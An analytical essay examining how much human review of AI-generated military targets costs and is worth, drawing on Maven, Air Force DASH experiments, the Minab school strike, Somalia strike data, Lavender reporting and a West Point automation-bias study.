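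Suppose a cell of 20 people can dismiss a bad nomination in 10 seconds. In one hour, it could dismiss 994 of them using less than 3 of its 20 person-hours. The remaining 17 or so would be enough for five or six full reviews. The cell could therefore make nearly 1,000 decisions in the hour, but it would approve only a handful of targets that needed careful verification. To approve hundreds, it would need many more people, much easier targets or much shorter checks.

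Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer thought he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. At these rates, approving 1,000 targets an hour would take 13 officers with Maven and 34 without it.

The estimate suggests that AI speeds up approval as well as target development, which makes the human bottleneck less severe than a fixed review time implies. But it is one person's guess, with no error rate, and it covers only the time to sign off on a target, not the time to verify it. Kraus quotes what seems to be the same officer describing the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." If other staff have already verified the target, 45 seconds may be enough. Otherwise, approval may be faster simply because nobody checked the target.

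According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has measured the speed and error rates of AI at a later step, where staff decide how to carry out a strike. It ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in 2025. Software companies and an in-house team built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military staff working without them. None of the experiments tested whether targets had been correctly identified.

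The first DASH sprint took place in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense reported that, according to officials, the tools let people address twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made.

In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools matched aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Staff working by hand produced 3 plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced 10 in roughly 8 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute.

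Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results to reporters, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive and put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the difference in tone. Both accounts could be correct, since people's plans can also contain errors.

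The Department of War also reported that in one case 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. If an officer checks plans from the 70% version one at a time until a valid one turns up, and the errors are unrelated, the officer will check 1.4 plans on average. The software and the officer together will then take less time than the 16 minutes it took to write plans by hand, as long as each check takes less than about 11 minutes. The errors are probably related, though, because one adjustment would have fixed so many of them. If the software makes the same mistake in every plan for a problem, checking a second or third plan will not help.

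Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one tool's solutions at a minute each would take more than 100 hours, but about 300 of them were ways of striking the same target, and an officer can stop after finding a good one. Each target nomination, however, may be a separate building with different people inside, so approving one does not remove the need to check the next. The speed-ups in planning therefore do not show that people could check targets at a similar rate.

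The third experiment, in September, used more complicated problems, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid. The higher success rate also reduces the work of checking, because a reviewer would need to look at about two human plans to find a valid one, but almost always just one from the best tool.

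The comparison favored the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said the Air Force had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The human participants had to remember about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written instructions into a form its software could use. Ohlund also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations.

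In the Air Force's model, drafting these plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. If every step took the same time and AI made one instantaneous, the process would be only 8% shorter. Developers may speed up the other steps, but until they do, a human check is only one of several causes of delay.

### Targets that leave during the check

For mobile targets, even a short delay can be expensive. Suppose that a launcher is equally likely to leave at any moment, however long it has been there. The chance that it is still in place after a delay is:

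chance = exp(−d/T)

Here d is the delay and T is the average time such launchers stay. If T is 30 minutes, a 10-minute check leaves a 72% chance of finding the launcher still there, and a one-hour check leaves 14%. The table shows how much the answer depends on the target.

| Average stay | 1-minute check | 10-minute check | 1-hour check | 3-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 37% | under 1% | under 1% |
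| 30 minutes | 97% | 72% | 14% | under 1% |
| 4 hours | over 99% | 96% | 78% | 47% |
| Fixed building | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These average stays are only examples, because good public figures for real launchers are scarce. The pattern of movement also matters. If crews always leave exactly 15 minutes after firing, no launchers are lost to a check that lets the weapon arrive within that time, but a slightly longer check loses them all. The last row, for a fixed building, applies only if the building itself is worth destroying, because the rockets inside can be moved.

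The check is also just one part of the delay. Suppose that analysts working by hand take two hours to find and document a launcher that stays for 30 minutes on average. They will find it still there about 2% of the time. AI cuts the two hours to 5 minutes. Out of 100 launchers, the following numbers would still be in place when the decision came:

- by hand, with no check: about 2
- with AI and no check: about 85
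- with AI and a 10-minute check: about 61
- with AI and a one-hour check: about 11

The 10-minute check reduces the number of launchers struck by 24 but preserves most of the benefit of AI. The one-hour check reduces it by 74 and removes almost nine-tenths of the benefit. For targets like these, the claim that a slow human check defeats the purpose of AI is largely correct. Before AI, nobody would have noticed this loss, because target development was so slow that nearly all the launchers had escaped before the check began.

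A force can reduce the number of strikes it loses to human checks. If a drone follows the launcher when it drives off, the force can still strike it, and T becomes the average time before the drone loses contact. Planners can also do some of the checking before the launcher appears. In the war with Iran, US forces struck roughly 4,000 dynamic targets while officially keeping a person in charge of each decision, so human approval does not make such strikes impossible. However, there is no figure for how many targets got away while somebody was deciding.

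A force can sometimes act very quickly even when several people are involved. Manson told Bateman that Ukrainian forces sometimes acted within seconds of US staff finding a possible target. The US staff were officially passing on "points of interest", not targets, and Ukraine decided whether to fire. The example therefore shows how fast two armies can share information, not how long a full check takes.

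### An enemy that does not check

The argument about enemy tempo starts from the same limit as Amdahl's law. However fast the software is, a process that needs a human decision moves at human speed. The essay in The Cipher Brief argues that an enemy may let software make the decision too and could then act many times faster. Chris Donahue, a general who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, expects this to happen. According to Kraus, he told Manson that adversaries would leave the United States no choice but to automate.

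The essay's evidence comes mainly from cyber attacks. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a person must approve every repair, attackers may get in first. The essay acknowledges that strikes on people and buildings are a harder case. It says only that adversaries "may" remove human decisions and gives no example of a military that gained an advantage by dropping approval for strikes.

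Defenders of human checks reply that speed matters most when two sides are racing to complete an action. For example, a ship under attack could be lost if the missile will arrive in 60 seconds and the check takes 90. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that some safeguards must be relaxed in defence against missiles and drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds. He would keep them for deliberate strikes, where a mistake about the law or the risk of escalation can do more damage than a delay.

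An enemy that chooses its own targets in seconds does not shorten the time available to strike the weapons store in the earlier examples. Faster planning still has some value, because a side that plans in one day can respond to events two days sooner than a side that takes three. But that advantage is much smaller than a comparison of seconds with hours implies.

An enemy launcher that is firing on friendly troops falls between these cases. If it fires every five minutes, a 10-minute check allows two more attacks, even if the launcher stays where it is. The calculation for fleeting targets leaves out this harm. But a launcher that has just fired is usually easier to identify than a building that may contain rockets, so the check can be shorter.

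An enemy can also exploit a force that shoots too quickly. Talbert describes Chinese military exercises in which one side used decoy artillery to draw strikes away from its real weapons, and the opposing side reportedly lost about half its forces. Even in missile defence, acting without a careful check can do harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile crews trusted the system's automated classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to their shooting down two friendly aircraft.

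## What a check is worth to the attacker: wrong targets and wasted weapons

Bombing a decoy or a shop uses up a weapon without hurting the enemy. A check that prevents the strike leaves that weapon for a real target, so it can help even a commander who cares only about winning. Whether checking adds more military value than it takes away depends on how often nominations are wrong, how well reviewers can tell wrong ones from right ones, and what the force would do with the weapons it saves.

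### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 900 of them correctly, and each strike uses one weapon. With no check, the force carries out 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on false positives, meaning people or objects wrongly classed as lawful targets.

Now suppose reviewers reject 70% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones. They remove 70 wrong nominations and 45 right ones, which leaves 115 weapons unused. Of the remaining 885 strikes, 855, or 97%, are aimed at the right targets.

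If the force has no other targets, the check leaves it with 45 fewer hits. If it has plenty, it can use the 115 weapons on those. Reviewers would have to go through about 1,130 nominations to fill 1,000 strikes. The force would then hit 966 real targets instead of 900, and 34 wrong ones instead of 100. AI makes extra nominations easy to produce, so a force that has it is more likely to run short of weapons than of targets, and in that respect AI makes a good check more valuable.

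The general rule is simple. If p is the share of nominations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and r the share of right ones that they reject, then:

share of strikes that are right = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

This is higher than p whenever c is greater than r. Reviewers who rejected nominations at random would have equal c and r, so they would improve nothing. A review too brief to find errors improves almost nothing.

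The value of the check in the example can also be written as a sum:

net value = 115W + 70H − 45V

V is the value of destroying a real target, W is the value of keeping a weapon for later, and H is the harm a wrong strike does to the attacker's own cause, apart from the wasted weapon. If H were zero, the check would benefit the attacker when W was more than 39% of V. If weapons were so plentiful that W was zero, the check would benefit the attacker only when H was more than 64% of V. This calculation leaves out reviewers' time and any targets that escape during the review.

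### How much a saved weapon matters

The assumption of one weapon per target is close to what US forces reported in Iran. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven had helped send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That is about 500 weapons a day.

US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the whole campaign. If each target took one weapon and the error rates matched those in the example, adding the check would have saved about 1,500 weapons, or more than four days of strikes at the campaign's average pace. This is only a rough idea of scale, because the real targets had already been through some human checks.

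Not every weapon is scarce, and a guided bomb is much easier to replace than a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that ships and submarines fire. The United States also keeps its exact missile stocks secret, so outsiders cannot tell from the number fired how many remain. But the effect of a check on a limited stock is easy to calculate. Suppose a force has 3,000 long-range missiles, fires 100 a day and receives 2 new ones a day. It will run out after about 31 days. If a check cuts the firing to 88.5 a day, the stock lasts about 35 days. The force then hits 85.5 real targets a day instead of 90, but about 210 more in total before the missiles run out.

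The value of those extra hits depends on when they come. Saving missiles helps a force a lot if it faces a long war or a second war elsewhere, but little if it expects to win, or to lose its launchers, in the first week.

### When the check is not worth it

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. In every row, reviewers still catch 70% of the wrong nominations and reject 5% of the right ones.

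| Situation | Real targets hit, no check | Real targets hit, with check | Wrong strikes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nominations, weapons to spare | 900 | 855 | 70 |
| 1,000 weapons, nominations to spare | 900 | 966 | 66 |
| 1,000 weapons, nominations to spare, 99% of them right | 990 | 997 | 7 |
| 1,000 nominated launchers that stay 30 minutes on average, a 10-minute check, weapons to spare | 900 | 613 | 70 or more |

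When 99% of nominations are right, the check adds only seven hits. If each review takes three person-hours, each extra hit requires about 470 hours of reviewing, compared with about 50 hours when 90% are right. At 99%, the reviewers would probably be more useful to a commander in other work.

In the launcher row, reviewers reject 45 real launchers, and another 242 drive away during the review. If each of those launchers then fires at an airbase, the weapons saved don't make up for the damage.

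A 2019 case shows how hard the choice can be. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, identifies it as a vehicle carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third, who gave his name as Barakat.

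The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. A few minutes' delay could have cost American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters, but it might have saved two farm workers if Barakat's account is right. Nobody had seen the vehicle, so without the software nobody would have had to make the decision.

### How often the software is wrong

The best-known results for Maven come from early tests, in which it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. Air Force Times reports the same 60% and 84% for objects in general and attributes the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

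The earliest models did even worse in unfamiliar places. Manson's book on Maven reports detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The Pentagon has since retrained the system and extended it with language models, and AI has improved a lot. The early figures are useful mainly as evidence that accuracy can drop by half or more when the weather or the landscape changes.

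Newer figures measure other things. The 97% success rate in the Air Force's third DASH experiment was for battle plans, not target identification. In 2026 Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is for small drones at the front and concerns targets the software misses.

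The figure "60% accuracy" does not distinguish between missing a real target and nominating a false one. When the software misses a tank, the force loses a chance to strike but wastes no weapon, and a reviewer who sees only the software's nominations cannot correct the error. A reviewer may well catch a bus labelled as a tank, which would otherwise waste a weapon.

The share of nominations that are wrong also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the software finds 60% of tanks and mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks. Around an armoured unit with 100 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, it will nominate 60 tanks and one civilian vehicle, so 98% of its nominations will be right. In a district with 100 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it will nominate 60 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, so only 38% will be right. Although the software is equally good in both places, a check would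 prevent almost no wasted strikes around the armoured unit but many in the district, where most strikes would otherwise be wasted.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Analysts who are right 84% of the time are wrong about once in six attempts. If a second analyst's errors were independent of the first's, both would be wrong less than 3% of the time, but snow or a good camouflage net is likely to fool both.

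The AI Guardrails Act, a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would require proof that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators, according to Just Security. The early version of Maven would have failed such a test. But militaries can use software and analysts together, so it would be more useful to compare analysts working by hand with analysts checking the software's output.

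Tal Mimran, who supplied the estimates of Gospel's output, has claimed that the 200th target it produces is as good as the first. Software does apply the same criteria throughout a long list, while a tired officer may lower the standard of evidence by the end. But consistent criteria can still be wrong, and if 10% of Gospel's nominations were wrong, the 200th would be as likely to be wrong as the first. Maven's results in snow also suggest that quality can change sharply when conditions change, even though the software stays the same.

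Later targets can also be less valuable than earlier ones, even if accuracy stays constant. Gospel may identify the 200th target as accurately as the first, but if the first is a headquarters and the 200th is a low-ranking fighter, striking the 200th will achieve much less.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US military investigation has preliminarily found US forces responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), which gives a death toll of at least 175, most of them children. Other counts are slightly lower. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* ranks the strike among the worst cases of US military action killing civilians in two decades.

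The school was on a former military site. The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. By then the conversion was visible from above, with three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the agency had anything newer.

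Later reports suggest that parts of the US government had newer information. In September, US media described further findings from the investigators, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV relayed in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed the bright walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. Just Security also cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike.

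The Pentagon has not publicly attributed the strike to AI, but according to the September reports, its investigators found that overreliance on AI was one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. According to CCTV, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

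The target's false label was years old and came from a human-run database, not from Maven. If the reports are right, the software contributed to the error because people assumed it was doing a check that it was not doing.

The investigation has moved slowly. President Trump first blamed Iran, then expressed uncertainty, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). That same week, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off for months on ordering the usual intelligence review.

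The report was nearly finished by October, but Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would be withheld until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said on 20 October that the investigation was still ongoing (transcribed in Rupar, 2026).

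### Which check could have caught it

Several checks could have revealed the mistake, and most are quick. The vetting times in the table come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Check | What it could have revealed | Time for one target |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the date on the intelligence | The description was years old | Under a minute |
| Opening a recent satellite image | The entrances, coloured walls and sports field | About 10 minutes |
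| Searching other intelligence systems | The analyst's note from 2019 | Perhaps an hour, with access to the right system |
| Vetting by the four intelligence agencies | Any of the above, if somebody looked | 48 hours if urgent, normally 10 working days |
| The commander's sign-off | Nothing, if the folder still called the site military | Seconds |

US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day. Checking a recent image of each target for 10 minutes would have taken about 167 person-hours, or one shift for 21 analysts. A three-hour review of every target would have taken 20 reviewers about 19 working days. Planning for the opening strikes took months, so staff could have finished either review before the war began.

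This is easier to see in hindsight, because reviewers did not know they were looking for a school, and an outdated label is only one of many possible errors. For example, a fresh image would not reveal that a warehouse had changed owners. It is also unclear which of these checks staff skipped and which they carried out badly. The Minab folder needed almost exactly the correction shown in the Joint Chiefs' sample folder, where "Unidentified Area" was changed to "Recreation Area".

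An old date would not have proved that the building was civilian either. The sensible response would have been to hold the target back until somebody had looked at a new image, which sacrifices far less military value than rejecting it. If commanders did receive warnings about the intelligence, somebody had already found the problem, and the commanders only had to take the building off the first day's list until they had an answer.

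Having more people read the same folder would have helped less, because they would have found the same false label. The checks that could have worked all involve getting information from outside the folder, or at least asking how old the folder is.

One known error among 1,000 targets does not show that US nominations were 99.9% right. The world learned about Minab because the missile killed so many children. A missile that hit an empty warehouse because of an equally old label would count as a successful strike, and perhaps nobody would ever discover the error.

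### More strikes and more civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars's November 2026 investigation compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The US military does not disclose which strikes used the software, so Shabibi could only compare the two periods as a whole. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
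|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, there would have been about 60 deaths in the second period. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

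The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also less certain than it looks. About 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period, and a little over 30 of 153 did in the second. If the true risk had not changed, a gap that large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes changed as well as the software. In March 2017, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for targeting somebody "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Nine months of the "before" period already fell under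 the looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the extra deaths, and according to the article in The Intercept, firm conclusions about AI's role are close to impossible. Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of wrong targets, because a strike on a real fighter can kill the people next door. The study does undermine the claim that AI made strikes safer. Even if the software greatly improved accuracy, that did not outweigh whatever else was increasing civilian deaths.

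In Somalia, the United States added AI and loosened its approval safeguards within the same year. More targets came in just as strikes had to meet fewer conditions. Nobody can tell from these figures what would have happened under the old rules, although the number of strikes would probably have risen less.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to the "protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no response from the Pentagon. US Africa Command rejected similar allegations from Amnesty International in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Later strikes will be harder to study. Africa Command announced at least 104 in Somalia between January and November 2026, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least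 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### What a wrong strike costs afterwards

Africa Command's reply to Amnesty suggests a military reason to take wrong strikes seriously. The command said allegations of civilian deaths help al-Shabaab, the armed group it is fighting, by making people distrust Somali, African Union and US forces. It was arguing that al-Shabaab invents or exaggerates such allegations, but true reports of civilian deaths presumably help the group at least as much as false ones.

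The Minab strike hurt the attacker politically. It drew international condemnation and raised questions about the use of AI in the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nearly eight months later, the administration was still answering questions about the dead children. In May and June, senators introduced several bills to restrict or regulate military AI. Just Security connects these with the wider attention to AI in war, so Minab was at most one cause among several. If the bills pass, commanders could face new limits on the software.

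These harms to the attacker are real, but nobody has measured them in units that can be compared with destroyed launchers. The Minab strike did not stop US forces from fighting, and they kept up the campaign for more than five weeks afterward.

It is still possible to calculate how much a wrong strike must harm the attacker for a check to be worthwhile. Suppose that one of 1,000 nominations is a school and the other 999 are real targets. Reviewers have a 70% chance of catching the school, but they also reject 5% of the real targets, or about 50. If weapons are plentiful, the check is worthwhile only if bombing the school would set the attacker back by more than the value of about 71 ordinary targets. A narrower check, such as opening a recent image, might wrongly reject only 5 targets. If it were as likely to catch the school, the threshold would fall to about 7 ordinary targets.

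## Checks too brief to find errors

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, and officially a person approved every strike. A force could keep up that pace if its reviewers approved everything without looking, so the pace alone doesn't show that human checks barely slow a force down. A writer for Just Security questions how much scrutiny each target could realistically have received that day.

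In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, careful reviewers approved 885 strikes, while reviewers who approve everything would approve all 1,000. Both forces can truthfully report a fast campaign with human approval, but the force with the worthless check will report a higher total. If nominations are plentiful, the careful force can replace the targets it rejected and reach the same total.

The number of nominations reviewers rejected would help, but the published totals for Iran omit it. Even a rejection rate can mislead, because it does not show whether reviewers rejected the right targets. A military could test its reviewers more directly by adding 100 known errors to the queue, such as folders that label schools as barracks, counting how many the reviewers approve, and then withdrawing all 100.

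### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known account of such a brief check concerns Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people on how likely they are to be fighters. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used the database to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects, with little human oversight. According to Truthdig's summary of the investigation, *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, and only to confirm that the target was male. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked that person. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the names were errors.

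At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 180 names an hour. A list of 30,000 would take 167 person-hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. At three hours per name, the same list would take 100 reviewers more than 110 working days. So if the account is accurate, the check took very little of the army's staff time.

Checking only whether a target was male would have found few errors. A man who had been given a fighter's old phone, for example, would pass. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 5 of those belong to women. The check removes the 5 and raises the share of correct names from 90% to 90.5%. It takes about 5.6 hours, or about one hour per error found, while a three-hour review of each name that caught 70 errors would take 43 hours per error. The short check finds each error faster but leaves 95 wrong names on the list.

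The 10% figure also suggests that better checking was possible. Somebody presumably calculated it by comparing a sample of names with other evidence, so a person with that evidence could recognise at least some of the errors.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who have orders to examine each target independently and verify that international law and the military's own restrictions permit the strike. Opinio Juris quotes another statement that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

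The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the military described its orders while Abraham's sources described what officers did. An officer ordered to examine every target independently could have spent 20 seconds or two hours on each. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully assess the +972 claims without access to the systems.

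In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the American researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give a third version. They think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders would accept. In this version, the important decision came before anyone reviewed a name. A commander who accepts a lower score gets a longer list with more errors in it, so each reviewer has more errors to find.

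If Abraham is right, the pace of strikes in Gaza shows only that checks which find almost no errors barely slow a campaign. If the military is right, its analysts really verified targets while keeping up a very high tempo, and that would be good evidence that real checks need not slow strikes much. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without review times or rejection rates.

### Time, independent information and freedom to refuse

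To find an error and stop the strike, a reviewer needs enough time, some information that does not simply repeat the software's output, and the freedom to say no. These conditions multiply:

share of errors stopped = i × n × s

Here i is the share of wrong nominations that the available information could expose, n is the chance that the reviewer notices the problem in the time allowed, and s is the chance that an objection stops the strike. The 70% catch rate in the earlier examples would need values of roughly 80% for i, 90% for n and 97% for s. If any of the three is zero, the check stops no wrong strikes.

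The table uses illustrative numbers to show how time and information interact. It assumes that a reviewer needs 10 minutes on average to notice a visible problem, is equally likely to spot it at any moment, and can always stop the strike.

| Time for the review | Information could expose 10% of errors | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | under 1% stopped | 2% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 32% | 57% |
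| 30 minutes | 10% | 48% | 86% |
| 3 hours | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Extending a check from 20 seconds to 30 minutes makes a big difference if the evidence is good. Extending it from 30 minutes to three hours adds very little unless the reviewer uses the extra time to get new evidence, such as another photograph, which a 20-second check doesn't allow. No amount of time spent on the existing file will reveal an error if the file contains no sign of one.

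Under a bipartisan bill in the US House, commanders would need a source other than AI to confirm any target that AI had proposed, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This rule would last for five years. The bill would exempt missile defence, presumably because there is no time for such a check.

A source can be free of AI without being independent, though. A second source is a useful check only if it could be right when the first one is wrong. If software nominates a building because a human-run database, like the one behind the Minab error, lists it as a barracks, an officer who looks it up in the same database learns nothing new. A fresh satellite image would be a better check, even if another AI model helped to read it.

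Freedom to refuse is harder to observe, because an officer can have it on paper but not in practice. A reviewer whose commander expects 200 targets by the evening may hesitate to delay the list because of a doubt. Reviewers may also have to give a written reason for rejecting a target but not for approving one. In the +972 account, officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, so agreeing was always the easy choice. If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, as reports suggest, somebody had the time and information to see the problem but could not stop the strike.

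Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation can cause errors even if none of its staff are biased towards machines. If standard procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy justifies, an officer who follows them will approve bad targets. Training that officer to be more sceptical would not help much.

Freedom to overrule a machine can also do harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own judgement and shot the aircraft down. A check before a strike needs to give people only the power to hold fire, not the power to fire against the system's assessment, as the Vincennes crew did.

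### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Even reviewers who have time, evidence and authority may defer to the software when that evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Most research on it comes from civilian work, and Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Each cadet did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of the features obscured.

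The cadet first gave an answer. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

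In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer, wrong advice from the AI led an estimated 8.3% of cadets to switch to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% of the public. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

These percentages probably understate how persuasive the AI was, because they seem to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, then among people who started with the right answer, wrong advice changed the minds of about 11% of cadets and 35% of the public. When the AI was wrong, cadets would then have ended up with the right answer about 69% of the time and the public about 34%.

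On this rough estimate, much of the difference between the groups comes from skill at the task. People who are guessing have little evidence of their own, so taking advice can be reasonable. But after adjusting for practice scores, the researchers still found that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice. They suggest that military and AI training may explain this but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

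Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the extra trust was unwarranted. A targeting staff that hears too optimistic an account of its software could make the same mistake.

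The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. This number is less reliable because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, so there was nothing to reject. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in roughly 519 of them, and the 45% is a share of 516, which is nearly all the rounds with advice.

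The results are moderately encouraging for a commander, because trained people resisted most of the wrong advice in seconds. But resisting it was easier in the experiment than it would be in a targeting cell. The cadets gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the software's yellow box first. The cadets were also volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, with no commander waiting for targets and no friendly troops under fire.

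The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Good software may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. If 99% of nominations are right and each review takes three hours, a reviewer will meet an error about once in 37 working days, and it would be hard to stay suspicious for that long.

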